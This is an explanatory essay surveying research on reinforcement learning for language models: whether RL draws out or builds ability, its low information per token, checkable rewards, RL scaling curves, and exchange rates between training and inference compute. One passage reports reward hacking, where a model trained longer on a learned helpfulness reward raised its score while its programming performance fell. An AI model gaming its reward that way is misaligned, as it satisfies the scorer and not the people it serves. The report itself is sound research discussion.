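Many researchers think of RL as elicitation, which means drawing out the best performance a model is already capable of. In Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, Nathan Lambert compares a base model to a Formula 1 car whose chassis and engine are fixed but which gets much faster over the season through other changes. His team raised its small model's average evaluation score from 35 to 48 by improving post-training while keeping pretraining mostly the same. He points out that a few thousand problems with RL teach a model more mathematics than millions of worked solutions, which would be odd if RL had to build the skill from nothing. Others think post-training teaches specific new skills, and Lambert accepts that this sometimes happens.

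*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen et al., 2025) tested the elicitation view by repeatedly sampling answers from base models and their RL-trained versions on the same problems. It compared their coverage, the share of problems solved at least once. With hundreds of attempts per problem, the base model should catch up if RL only makes good answers more frequent, whereas the trained model should still solve more problems if RL creates ability.

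Yue's team compared base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters to versions trained with reinforcement learning, using mathematics, programming and visual problems. The trained models were well ahead with one attempt per problem, but the base models passed them somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts. In one experiment, the team itself trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition problems. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

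| Problems | Attempts | Base model | After 150 steps | After 450 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 2,000 training problems | 1 | 9.9 | 26.1 | 42.5 |
| | 256 | 67.2 | 66.3 | 64.3 |
| 821 similar problems held back | 1 | 10.2 | 25.1 | 28.3 |
| | 256 | 69.1 | 68.3 | 63.9 |
| MATH500, a different test | 1 | 34.5 | 74.4 | 76.3 |
| | 256 | 96.2 | 97.2 | 95.4 |

In another comparison, on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, the base model solved 23 at least once. The trained model solved 19 at least once, all of which the base model had also solved. On a set of programming problems, the trained model solved 20, and the base model solved all but one of those.

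A base model with 256 tries might reach the right number by luck, so Yue's team read the reasoning behind its rarest successes on the GSM8K word problems. For 24 of the 25 problems that the base model solved less than 5% of the time, at least one chain of thought was sound. The pattern was the same in programming, which is also hard to pass by guessing. The measure can also detect real growth. When researchers fine-tuned a small model on DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning, a method called distillation, its coverage rose above the base model's at every number of attempts.

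Yue and colleagues conclude that RL, as researchers currently practise it, keeps a model within the limits of its base model. They suggest this happens because the model can only learn from attempts it makes, and pretraining determines which attempts those are. They leave open whether much larger runs would exceed those limits.

### Replies to Yue

The table hints at a different explanation. Between steps 150 and 450, the one-attempt score rose by 16 points on the training problems but only 3 on the similar ones, while coverage fell on every set. By step 450 the model had seen each training problem about 29 times, whereas DeepSeek-R1-Zero went through its questions 1.6 times.

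Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* that only training on problems the model has not yet solved could extend what it can solve. Suppose a model gets a problem right in one of eight training attempts. If its true success rate is one in eight, its chance of at least one success in 256 attempts is $1-(7/8)^{256}$, which is practically 1. More training on that problem can't raise coverage, but it still concentrates probability on a few favoured solutions and may hurt performance on other problems.

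In their own run with a 7-billion-parameter model, continuing training from the 5th pass through the data to the 20th raised one-attempt accuracy on two hard benchmarks from 37.3% to 37.7% but cut coverage from 75.2% to 70.6%. Early in training, the model solved some problems that the base model had failed 256 times, but a larger number were no longer solved. Some of the new successes may be luck, since a problem with a one-in-a-thousand chance of success fails 256 times in a row about 77% of the time. Stronger evidence comes from another experiment, in which Chen's team trained only on problems with no successes in eight attempts, and coverage rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. Because all eight attempts had failed, this training could only work by making failed approaches less likely. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, which would have cancelled this signal entirely.

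*Flat-RLVR* (2026) similarly reports that a model trained with GRPO could no longer solve 6.3% of the problems the base model could solve, but newly solved 5.4%. The falling total in Yue's experiments therefore combines gains and losses.

In ProRL, a 2025 project, NVIDIA researchers argued that prolonged RL does extend what a model can solve. Their run lasted about 2,100 steps, an estimate based on Khatri and colleagues' description of their own 7,400-step run as 3.5 times larger. Yue's controlled run stopped at 450 steps. Chen's result suggests that more steps on the same problems would make coverage worse, so a longer run probably also needs new or harder problems.

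*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) supports the elicitation view for easy problems and short training. It collected 29 word problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model got wrong before RL and right afterwards. With 64 attempts at each, the base model solved all 29. Short training mostly taught the model to format its answers properly, and longer training added a modest improvement in reasoning.

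Researchers have also studied the models' internals, with mixed results. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) finds that RL changed which outputs a model produces but not how it internally represents arithmetic errors. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) tracked internal features associated with reasoning and found 13 that were near zero in the first RL checkpoints and significant by the end, which it takes as evidence that RL built new behaviour from scratch. However, the base model may have been able to solve the same problems without those features.

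*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that RL creates new abilities by improving simple sub-skills until the model can chain them together. For example, suppose a solution has ten steps and the model gets each one right half the time. A single attempt then succeeds about once in a thousand tries, and 256 attempts have only a 22% chance of including a success. If training raises the success rate for each step to 90%, a single attempt succeeds 35% of the time. This improvement could be described as a new ability or as greater reliability at ten old ones.

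I doubt the dispute has an answer in the form people usually put it.

A language model gives nearly every text some probability, so even a very weak model would eventually produce a right answer given enough attempts, as Yue's team acknowledges. "New ability" is therefore well defined only for a stated number of attempts. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a current consensus that RL makes a model more reliable where the base model already succeeds, and may produce new behaviour near the edge of its competence. If the base model never produces a right answer, RL has no correct answer to reinforce.

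None of these experiments used a model above 32 billion parameters, so their numbers may not apply to the largest systems. They do suggest that RL leaves much of the base model's ability still to be drawn out. Across six RL algorithms, the share of problems the trained model solved in one attempt stayed more than 40 points below the share the base model solved at least once in 256 attempts.

### Little information per token

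Ord argues in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) that RL gives a model far less to learn from than pretraining does for the same amount of computing. In pretraining, the model gets feedback on its prediction of every token. Ord estimates that each token still carries about 3 bits of new information late in training, when most tokens are fairly predictable. In RL with pass-or-fail scoring, the model receives at most one bit for a whole attempt, and it averages a full bit only if it succeeds about half the time. At a 2% success rate, the average is 0.14 bits.

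If an attempt yields less than one bit of information and takes 10,000 tokens, that is less than 0.0001 bits per token. For long software tasks, where Ord guesses that an attempt takes a million output tokens, it is less than a millionth of a bit per token. He estimates that the overall loss of efficiency is a factor of between 1,000 and 1,000,000.

DeepSeek's figures allow a rough check of Ord's range. The 5.3 million attempts gave R1-Zero at most 5.3 million bits about the correctness of its answers, or about 50 bits per GPU-hour. Pretraining on 14.8 trillion tokens at 3 bits each, over the 2.7 million GPU-hours that the 3.75% figure implies, gave about 16 million bits per GPU-hour. That is roughly 300,000 times as many, which is within Ord's range.

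Those 5.3 million bits would fit in two thirds of a megabyte, which is very little information for making a model that is weak at competition mathematics strong at it. This fits the elicitation view, since selecting good habits a model already has takes much less information than teaching it new facts. DeepSeek similarly says that its base model could already produce plausible solutions for RL to select from because the pretraining data contained a lot of mathematics and code. The argument isn't conclusive, because a system can also work out a great deal from very little outside feedback. DeepMind's Go programs, for example, became superhuman by playing against themselves and learning who won.

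Ord also cautions that his figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, not measurements of what it does learn. He adds that partial credit can carry more than one bit, and that a bit about whether a solution works may be worth more than a bit about the exact wording of a hasty online comment. His best guess is that RL produces deep ability in the areas developers train on and less of the broad, unplanned improvement that came with larger pretraining runs. The R1-Zero results only partly fit this pattern. Mathematics improved greatly and instruction-following was poor, but the science score also rose by 17 points, although the training set included science questions.

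### Why the answers need to be checkable

Every update depends on the score, so a wrong score trains the model in the wrong direction. DeepSeek therefore chose mathematics questions with a definite final answer, programming tasks with tests, multiple-choice science questions and logic puzzles. It left out mathematical proofs because it had no dependable way to mark them. Multiple-choice questions can still reward bad reasoning, because a model that guesses among four options is right a quarter of the time, and training then reinforces whatever reasoning came before a correct guess.

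A checker also has to be fast. DeepSeek did little RL on software engineering because running the tests took too long, and it gave this as the reason R1 improved only slightly on those tasks. Since R1's release in January 2025, developers have trained agents much more heavily on software tasks.

No program can grade writing or general helpfulness, so DeepSeek trained a second model to predict which answers people would prefer. Scores from such a model are easier to exploit than a program's checks. When DeepSeek trained longer on its helpfulness model's scores, the reward kept rising while performance on competitive programming fell, a failure known as reward hacking. DeepSeek therefore used these preference scores only in the last 400 steps of the final 1,700-step stage of R1's training.

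## Is there a scaling law for reinforcement-learning compute?

DeepSeek's RL run for R1-Zero used only a few percent as much compute as pretraining. A developer deciding whether to use ten times more RL compute would want a scaling curve like the ones Kaplan's and Hoffmann's teams drew for pretraining. In 2025, Epoch AI knew of no rigorous research on scaling laws for this kind of training, but several teams have published some since.

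### A curve with a ceiling

In October 2025, Khatri and colleagues reported experiments that took more than 400,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia's GB200 chips. In most of them, they trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 53,000 mathematics problems, and more compute meant more passes through the same problems. They held back 1,000 problems for testing. Every 100 training steps, the model made 16 attempts at each of these, and the team recorded the average pass rate. The pass rates followed an S-shaped curve:

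$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^{B}}$$

$R(C)$ is the pass rate after $C$ GPU-hours of RL. The other symbols describe the curve:

- $R_0$ is the pass rate at the start.
- $A$ is the ceiling, the pass rate that the curve approaches with unlimited RL compute.
- $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain.
- $B$ sets how steeply the curve rises.

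The team combined the best existing methods into a recipe it calls ScaleRL. In its standard form, ScaleRL had a ceiling of 61%, a midpoint of 2,542 GPU-hours and a $B$ of 1.92. With this $B$, going from 10% to 90% of the possible gain takes $81^{1/1.92} \approx 10$ times the compute, because $(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B$ has to fall from 9 to 1/9, a factor of 81.

Researchers usually fit pretraining curves with a power law, which here would be $R = A - D/C^B$, with $D$ a constant. Khatri's team tried this on its longest run. The power law predicted a ceiling of 100% when fitted to the data from 1,500 to 50,000 GPU-hours, and 74% when fitted to the data from 5,000 to 50,000. The run levelled off near 65%. The S-curve predicted 64.5% from both ranges.

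That run was also the main test of prediction. The team fitted the S-curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours and continued training to 100,000, and the measured pass rates stayed close to the forecast. This test was easier than it sounds because, by the fitted values (a midpoint of about 10,900 GPU-hours and a $B$ of 1.70), the model had already made 93% of its eventual gain at 50,000 GPU-hours and reached 98% at 100,000. The second half of the run added about three percentage points at most. When the team repeated a smaller run three times, the fitted ceilings differed by up to 1.5 points either way. A second forecast, for the larger Llama 4 Scout model, went from 16,000 GPU-hours to 45,000, or from 90% to 98% of the gain by the same arithmetic.

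A developer would learn much more from a forecast made while the curve was still steep. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) considered making such a forecast for their own, shorter runs, but concluded that nobody can reliably identify the ceiling before a run gets close to it. They fitted a straight line against the logarithm of compute instead.

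### Why ceilings differ

Khatri's team compared ScaleRL with recipes based on four published ones and found that it had the highest ceiling. The recipe based on DeepSeek's GRPO became unstable after about 6,000 GPU-hours because too many attempts reached the length limit. Some of the differences came from small technical choices. The chips that generate attempts run different software from the chips that train on them, so they calculate slightly different token probabilities for the same model. Calculating the final layer with higher precision on both sides raised the fitted ceiling from 52% to 61%.

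Other changes raised the ceiling but slowed early progress. When the team let the model write up to about 32,000 tokens per attempt instead of 14,000, the ceiling rose from 61% to 64.5%, but the midpoint moved from about 2,500 GPU-hours to 11,300. Smaller batches did better at first, but larger ones overtook them. A developer who compared these options in a short experiment would choose the ones that do worse in longer training.

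The starting model also matters a lot. Llama 4 Scout had a ceiling of 71% and passed the 8-billion-parameter model's best result with a sixth of the RL compute.

Some of the low ceilings probably reflect faulty training more than a limit of the model. When Khatri's team reversed one choice at a time in the finished recipe, including the precision fix, the ceiling moved by no more than about two points. The precision fix had added nine points in a weak recipe but added almost nothing for the same model in a good one, although it still helped Scout. Once training is stable, the remaining choices mostly affect how quickly the model approaches its ceiling.

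### Model size and pretraining

A month before Khatri's study, Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, had published a different curve. They trained 63 models with GRPO on more than 50,000 mathematics problems, starting from Qwen2.5 models with between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters. They measured the failure rate $L$, which is one minus the pass rate, on 500 held-out problems. For a model with $N$ parameters, it followed a power law:

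$$L \propto C^{-k(N)}, \qquad k(N) = \frac{K_{\max}}{1 + N_0/N}$$

The exponent $k(N)$ sets how fast failures fall as compute grows. If it were 0.1, ten times the compute would remove about a fifth of the failures. The exponent grows with model size but levels off towards $K_{\max}$, with noticeably smaller gains beyond 32 billion parameters. Early in training, the 32-billion model was ahead of the 72-billion one at equal compute, because a smaller model can take more steps. Using only the models up to 32 billion parameters, Tan's team closely predicted how fast the 72-billion model would learn. The same formula fitted Llama 3 models from 1 to 70 billion parameters.

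Tan's power law has no ceiling below 100%, because $L$ falls towards zero as compute grows. Khatri's long run showed that its own model does have such a ceiling. Both results can hold over the ranges the teams measured, because Tan's data come from the steep part of training, where a curve with a ceiling looks much like one without. The largest Qwen model peaked at a pass rate of about 59%. Tan's formula is therefore useful for comparing model sizes, but it's a poor predictor of the pass rate a very long run would reach.

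Neither curve predicts much about performance in other subjects. After RL on mathematics, Tan's models improved on mathematics tests they hadn't trained on, but they hardly improved in programming or science, and the larger ones got worse at logic puzzles. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model and a Gemma model on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both got better at mathematics, but on many other tests one improved and the other got worse.

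Shen's team used chess to vary pretraining and RL together, which is very expensive with ordinary language models. They pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, fine-tuned them to write out possible continuations before choosing a move, and then ran RL on puzzles with known solutions. Across 36 combinations of pretraining and RL, the loss after pretraining predicted well how many puzzles a model would solve after a given amount of RL. Models with more pretraining also gained more from each tenfold increase in RL compute. A billion-parameter language model trained on mathematical text showed the same pattern. A scaling law for RL compute alone would therefore leave out pretraining, one of the main factors that determine the result.

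Cheng's team also proposes an explanation for the shapes of these curves. In its simplified model, a solver first chooses a strategy and then carries it out, and RL makes the strategies that work more likely. The chance of choosing a good strategy then rises roughly along an S-curve, whose middle is close to a straight line on a logarithmic axis. The proof needs strong assumptions, such as that training problems don't overlap in the features the solver uses to choose a strategy.

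### A longer test in video games

The longest extrapolations come from outside language modelling. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) trained small game-playing networks at Google DeepMind on two games, Starpilot and Craftax. These agents learn from scratch by playing, with no pretraining on text. The researchers scored them with Elo by running two agents on the same set of game levels and counting a win on each level for whichever earned more points.

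On runs between $10^{15}$ and $10^{17}$ FLOP, the best agent's Elo rose by 241 points per tenfold increase in compute in Starpilot and by 224 in Craftax. At $10^{18}$ FLOP, the fitted lines were about 40 points too high in one game and about 40 too low in the other. At $10^{19}$ FLOP, a hundred times beyond the fitted data, both were about 80 points too high. In Starpilot, 80 points is a third of the predicted gain from ten times the compute, so the agent did only as well as the line predicts for a little under half the compute it used. Part of the shortfall may come from network size, since for these last runs the team trained only the size its formula recommended.

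The best network size, measured as computation per frame of the game, grew roughly as compute to the power 0.44, close to the 0.5 in Hoffmann's recipe for language models. The trend wasn't smooth. In Craftax, a larger network did better than a smaller one at $10^{14}$ FLOP, worse at $3 \times 10^{14}$ and better again at $10^{15}$. Zheng's team thinks that around $3 \times 10^{14}$ the agents were replacing one skill with another. They had learned to fight enemies for points, but stopped once they learned to enter a dungeon, which earned more. A network doesn't need to be bigger to replace a skill, and the smaller one had seen more of the game for the same compute. Because such effects depend on how each game gives rewards, the team doubts that one scaling law can cover every RL environment.

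### What OpenAI's charts imply

Companies rarely publish RL curves for their largest models, though OpenAI is a partial exception. *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (Ord, November 2025) uses OpenAI's launch charts to compare RL with inference. The o1 charts plot accuracy on the AIME against RL compute and against inference compute, both on logarithmic axes spanning a factor of 100. Over that range, accuracy rose from about 33% to about 66% with more RL compute and from about 20% to about 80% with more inference compute.

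The RL line therefore gains 33 points over two orders of magnitude, or 16.5 points per tenfold increase. To climb the 60 points from 20% to 80%, it would need

$$\frac{60}{16.5} \approx 3.6 \text{ orders of magnitude}, \qquad 10^{3.6} \approx 4{,}000$$

Ord describes the RL slope as almost exactly half the inference slope. He arrives at a 10,000-fold increase by treating it as exactly half, so that RL needs four orders of magnitude more compute where inference needs two. Calculating directly from his numbers gives a little under 5,000-fold.

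Ord checks the estimate against a chart from the launch of o3, which plots accuracy on a different version of the AIME against training compute, over three orders of magnitude for o1 and a fourth for o3. Accuracy rose from about 26% to 88%, or 15.5 points per tenfold increase, so the climb from 20% to 80% would take about 7,400 times the compute. He assumes that these lines are the middle part of an S-curve. Fitting an S-curve from 0% to 100% instead of a straight line changes the o1 estimate to about 11,000 and the o3 estimate to about 4,500. The charts are only precise enough to put the multiple at several thousand to ten thousand.

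Ord also compares how many tokens successive models need to reach the same score. On OpenAI's charts, o3 needs about a third as many tokens as o1. OpenAI trained o3 with about ten times the RL compute, so a tenfold increase in RL compute had about the same effect as a threefold increase in inference compute, as his rule predicts. GPT-5 needs about a third as many tokens as o3 on software engineering and science tests, but this is weaker evidence because Ord has to assume that GPT-5 used ten times as much RL compute as o3.

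The o1 panel may overstate the gain from RL. If the more heavily trained versions also wrote longer answers, as R1-Zero did, some of the rise from 33% to 66% came from extra inference compute.

### Epoch AI's objections

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), published in February, accepts part of this. Where a model can already solve a task with more inference compute, more inference often seems more efficient than more RL. Epoch AI doubts the size of the gap, though, because Ord read his slopes from a handful of points on charts without numbers on the compute axis, and scaling trends often depend on details that outsiders can't see. (Its other main argument, that the price of a given capability falls quickly, concerns inference costs.)

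The small number of data points is a weakness. The missing compute values matter less, because the slope can be estimated from relative compute, which OpenAI included on a later version of the o1 chart.

Epoch AI's objection about methods is more serious. In Khatri's comparison, ScaleRL's curve was more than twice as steep as GRPO's. If better methods doubled the slope on OpenAI's chart to 33 points per tenfold increase, going from 20% to 80% would take about 66 times the compute instead of 4,000 times. An estimate this sensitive to the slope shouldn't carry much weight in a long-term forecast. Epoch AI also suggests that OpenAI had little reason to use RL compute efficiently while it was such a small part of the total cost, and that much of the later effort went into new subjects rather than further gains in mathematics and code. Both explanations are plausible but hard to check from outside.

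But the steepness of ScaleRL's curve doesn't transfer directly to OpenAI's models either. In Khatri's formula, with a floor of 0% and a ceiling of 100%, the points on OpenAI's charts correspond to a $B$ of about 0.3, compared with 1.1 to 2.4 for Khatri's long runs. Khatri's model made most of its gain within about one order of magnitude of compute and then levelled off, whereas OpenAI's accuracy kept rising over four. Nobody outside OpenAI knows enough about its training to explain the difference. OpenAI might, for example, have added new problems as compute grew, while Khatri's team reused the same set.

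Ord argues that OpenAI's competitors can't be scaling much better, since their reasoning models perform about as well as OpenAI's. This is fairly weak evidence, because a benchmark score doesn't show how much RL compute went into the model.

### Why early growth in RL was nearly free

Even if Ord's slope is right, RL has improved models with relatively little added compute, because its use of compute started from almost nothing. Suppose pretraining takes 1 unit of compute. The table shows total training compute as RL compute increases tenfold at a time.

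| RL compute | Total training compute | Total compared with the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.09 times |
| 1 | 2 | 1.8 times |
| 10 | 11 | 5.5 times |
| 100 | 101 | 9.2 times |

On the o1 slope, each tenfold increase in RL compute adds about 16 points on the AIME, until the curve flattens. Raising RL compute from 0.01 to 1 times pretraining compute adds 33 points and doubles total training compute. The next hundredfold increase would add another 33 points but multiply the total by about 50.

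Ord uses the step from 1.01 to 1.1 to illustrate the move from o1 to o3, though OpenAI hasn't published the actual totals for either model. If the illustration is about right, OpenAI paid 9% more for training and got an improvement that would otherwise have required three times as much inference compute for every answer. By his estimate, developers had increased RL compute about a millionfold by November 2025 while at most doubling the cost of training. Another millionfold increase would multiply the total training cost by nearly a million, which is impossible for the foreseeable future. He expected one or two more tenfold or hundredfold increases before RL scaling stopped being cheap.

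### How large RL's share has become

All of this depends on where a developer stands in that table, which few developers disclose. Estimates differ widely even for DeepSeek-R1. Epoch AI's 2025 article used about $6 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP and 2 trillion generated tokens, or 20% of pretraining, while Khatri's team calculated 3.75% from GPU-hours. DeepSeek's settings for R1-Zero support the lower figure. Even if all 5.3 million of its attempts had reached the length limit, they would have produced only about a tenth of Epoch AI's token count, putting RL's share near 2%.

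Some reasoning models used even less RL compute. Epoch AI estimates that it was under 1% of the base model's pretraining compute for Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra and under 0.01% for Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning, although both did well on benchmarks. Their developers had first fine-tuned them on reasoning generated by DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, respectively, so both models got much of the benefit of the RL used to train those two.

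In January 2025, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that every company's spending on RL was still small and that all were rushing to raise it to hundreds of millions of dollars and beyond. Epoch AI made a rough forecast of this growth. OpenAI released o3 four months after o1, with ten times the RL compute. Three more such steps would take about a year and multiply RL compute by a thousand. If the largest training runs used less than a thousand times as much compute as RL, RL would catch up with them within about a year, probably by 2026. After that, RL compute could grow only as fast as total training compute, about fourfold a year. On the o1 slope, increasing RL compute tenfold every four months would add about 50 points a year, while increasing it fourfold a year would add about 10. Epoch AI added that a shortage of suitable problems might stop the growth in RL compute earlier,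 and that better data or algorithms might keep progress fast after that growth slowed.

Tan's results make the shortage of problems look less urgent. Models trained on a small set of problems, repeated up to 25 times, did about as well as models that saw a new problem each time, though 100 repetitions led to overfitting. But these results measure ordinary pass rates, and the same repetition may still reduce coverage, as it did in Chen's experiments.

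xAI seems to have reached the limit early. Its launch video for Grok 4, in July 2025, included a chart with bars for pretraining and RL compute. Ord reads the chart as showing that the two were about equal, which would put Grok 4 in the third row of the table, but it's a marketing chart that outsiders can't verify. In November 2025, Ord thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic hadn't quite reached that point but were probably close.

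Later evidence is patchy. In June 2025, SemiAnalysis' *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* described most laboratories' RL spending as small compared with pretraining. SemiAnalysis' later *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, so 18 months of progress came only from post-training and more RL compute. It adds that OpenAI has since fixed its pretraining problems and can scale both pretraining and RL. A larger pretraining run would also lower RL's share of training compute, so RL could grow further before adding much to the total.

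The clearest claim that RL took more than half of a model's training compute concerns Cursor, a smaller developer that makes a programming tool. *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), an article by the marketing agency Digital Applied, reports that Cursor disclosed using more compute on RL for its Composer 1.5 model than on pretraining the base model. The article also reports a 20-fold increase in RL on an unchanged base. This evidence is second-hand, and RL can overtake pretraining more easily when the base model is modest in size.

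These reports agree with the first half of Epoch AI's forecast, that RL compute would approach pretraining compute by about 2026. They don't show whether progress from RL then slowed, because the largest developers don't publish how they divide their training compute.

The best share for RL also seems to rise with the budget. In Shen's chess experiments, the best split for the 20-million-parameter model gave RL 5% of the compute at small budgets and 32% at larger ones. We can't infer the right share for a commercial language model from chess models that small, but the results suggest that an efficient developer would raise RL's share as its budget grew, and that a rising share isn't necessarily a sign of trouble with pretraining.

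### Four tests for a law

The studies measure different things and push their predictions to different lengths:

| Source | What it trained | Compute measured in | Performance measured as | Longest prediction checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khatri and colleagues | Two language models, mostly on mathematics | GPU-hours | Pass rate on held-out problems | 2 to 3 times the compute |
| Tan and colleagues | Language models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters | FLOP | Failure rate on held-out problems | From 32 to 72 billion parameters |
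| Zheng and colleagues | Game-playing agents | FLOP | Elo | 100 times the compute |
| Ord | Nothing; reads OpenAI's charts | Relative compute | AIME accuracy | None |

Kaplan's pretraining measurements cover eight orders of magnitude. Khatri's fits cover less than two, from 1,500 to 100,000 GPU-hours. They also leave out the first pass through the problems, when scores rise quickly and don't follow the curve. OpenAI's charts cover four orders of magnitude with very few points.

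The evidence that gains can be predicted is stronger for RL than for inference, because teams have made RL forecasts and then checked them. For language models, though, the successful forecasts covered only a short stretch of training or were made late in it, and Cheng's team found that the forecasts' reliability depends on the mix of training problems and on the test.

Changing the training method changes the law's fitted numbers and may break the law itself. The S-shaped curve held in nearly all of the experiments that Khatri's team ran with stable recipes, but its ceiling changed with the batch size, the length limit and the starting model. The recommended split of pretraining compute between model size and data has also changed, but the pretraining loss kept a clear meaning. The RL ceiling is a pass rate on problems chosen by one team, so it doesn't show what the ceiling would be on another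 set.

The choice of axes can even decide whether a law appears. In Craftax, Zheng's agents followed a straight line when the team measured them by Elo, but a straight line fit the same agents badly when the team used average points per game. The choice also affects how large an efficiency gain looks. Khatri's team measured compute in GPU-hours, which include time when chips sit idle, and one of its largest efficiency gains came from an arrangement that keeps the chips busier. Much of that gain would disappear if the team measured compute in FLOP.

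## How much of one kind of compute replaces another?

A developer can often reach the same score with a larger training run or with more computation on each answer. The exchange rate between the two is how many times more of one kind of compute makes up for a given cut in the other. These rates compare multiples, but a training run takes billions of times as much compute as one answer. Using 15 times the compute per answer therefore adds little compared with the training run for one user, but a lot for a company answering billions of questions.

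### An exchange rate from a board game

The cleanest measurement comes from Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing pieces on a board and the first to connect their own two sides wins. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) used AlphaZero, DeepMind's method for learning a game through self-play, in which a network suggests moves and a tree search explores possible continuations. Jones trained about 200 models on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, varying network size and training length, then played the saved versions against one another to compute Elo ratings. Zero is the rating of a program that plays perfectly on these boards.

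During training, every search examined 64 positions per move. Jones then let the finished players search anywhere from 1 to 512 positions. On the 9×9 board, a player trained with ten times the compute needed about 15 times less compute per move to reach the same Elo, until the search was down to a single position. Jones had expected that much less test-time compute would be needed to replace training compute, because a search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve play in every position that might come up.

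The exchange rate between training and search isn't constant, even in Hex. Villalobos and Atkinson (2023) replicated and extended Jones's experiment in *Trading off compute in training and inference*. Weak players needed a little over 40 times more search to make up for a tenfold cut in training. Strong players needed only about 13 times more search to make up for a 40-fold cut, or roughly 5 times more for each tenfold cut. Jones's figure of 15 lies between these two rates. Near perfect play, the trade-off disappeared.

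### Estimates for language models

Villalobos and Atkinson also estimated how far other techniques could move compute between training and inference. Their largest estimates, converted into multiples, are below.

| Technique | Evidence from | Training compute | Inference compute per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train a smaller model on more text | Language (the Chinchilla formula) | 16 times more | 5 times less |
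| Prune the least important parameters and retrain | Vision | 10 times more | 10 times less |
| Search further ahead | Hex, weak players | 10 times less | 40 times more |
| Sample many answers, check only a few | Programming | 10 times less | 28 times more |
| Sample many answers, check all of them | Programming | 1,000 times less | 1,000,000 times more |

The last row is an extrapolation over twice the range of the data, and Villalobos and Atkinson had low confidence in it. On an easier mathematics test, taking more samples eventually stopped improving results. They found too little data to estimate a rate for chain of thought, so none of these figures covers the technique that reasoning models depend on most.

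From this evidence they drew rules of thumb for language models. On most language tasks, cutting training compute by a factor of 10 would take 10 to 100 times more inference compute. Cutting it by a factor of 100 would take 100 to 1,000 times more, and would be possible only on tasks that involve sequential reasoning or split into easier parts.

*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, August 2026) provides more direct evidence. It groups public benchmark results by the models' estimated training compute. To score 70% on GPQA Diamond, the graduate-level science test, models trained with about $10^{24}$ FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens, and models trained with about $10^{25}$ FLOP needed 111,300. The paper gives the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, but the two counts differ by a factor of 14, or 1.16 orders of magnitude, which is very close to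 Jones's rate.

The agreement may be a coincidence. The groups contain different models from different dates, so some of the gap probably reflects better training methods. Developers of closed models rarely disclose training compute, so the groups themselves are uncertain. Token counts also don't measure compute directly, because smaller models use less compute per token. If a model trained with a tenth of the compute is about a third the size, as the Chinchilla recipe implies, each of its tokens takes about a third of the inference compute, so generating 14 times as many tokens takes only 4 or 5 times the compute.

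### Ord's chain of estimates

Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used roughly 100 times more pretraining compute than the last. Ord asked how much inference or RL compute would give a similar improvement, and calculated it in two links:

1. A 100-fold increase in training compute is worth about 1,000 times more inference, an estimate he attributes to both Jones and Villalobos and Atkinson.
2. RL needs twice as many orders of magnitude as inference for the same gain, by his reading of OpenAI's charts. Three orders of magnitude become six, or 1,000,000 times more RL compute.

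Neither original source supports 1,000 as a central estimate of how many times more inference is needed to match 100 times the pretraining. At Jones's rate, two tenfold increases in training are equivalent to 15 × 15 = 225 times the inference. For Villalobos and Atkinson, 1,000 is the top of a range that starts at 100. Ord's earlier essay for Forethought, *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, used the same two sources to estimate that 10 times more inference is often equivalent to 0.5 to 1 orders of magnitude of pretraining. By that estimate, the inference needed is between 100 and 10,000 times as much, and 1,000 is the midpoint on a logarithmic scale.

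Because the second link doubles the orders of magnitude, it squares the first number, along with any error in it.

| Basis for the first link | Inference worth 100 times the pretraining | RL compute, at Ord's rate |
|---|---|---|
| Villalobos and Atkinson, low end | 100 times | 10,000 times |
| Ruiloba Portilla's token counts | about 200 times | about 40,000 times |
| Jones | 225 times | about 50,000 times |
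| Villalobos and Atkinson, high end (Ord's figure) | 1,000 times | 1,000,000 times |

Using Jones's rate therefore cuts Ord's final figure about 20-fold, but scaling RL is still an impractical way to gain a GPT generation. If RL already takes as much compute as pretraining, using 50,000 times more RL compute would multiply total training compute by 25,000.

The second link matters more. Epoch AI suggested that better methods might double the RL slope on OpenAI's charts. RL compute would then have to grow by about the same factor as inference compute for the same gain, so even Ord's 1,000-fold increase in inference compute would translate into only about 1,000 times more RL compute. That would be very expensive, but comparable to past increases in pretraining compute.

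Jones's result is also a poor fit for the first link. AlphaZero starts from random play, without pretraining, so all of its training compute in Hex is RL compute. Ten times more RL compute had the same effect as 15 times more search in Hex, but only 3 times more inference on OpenAI's charts. The Hex result therefore only suggests how pretraining trades off against inference in a language model.

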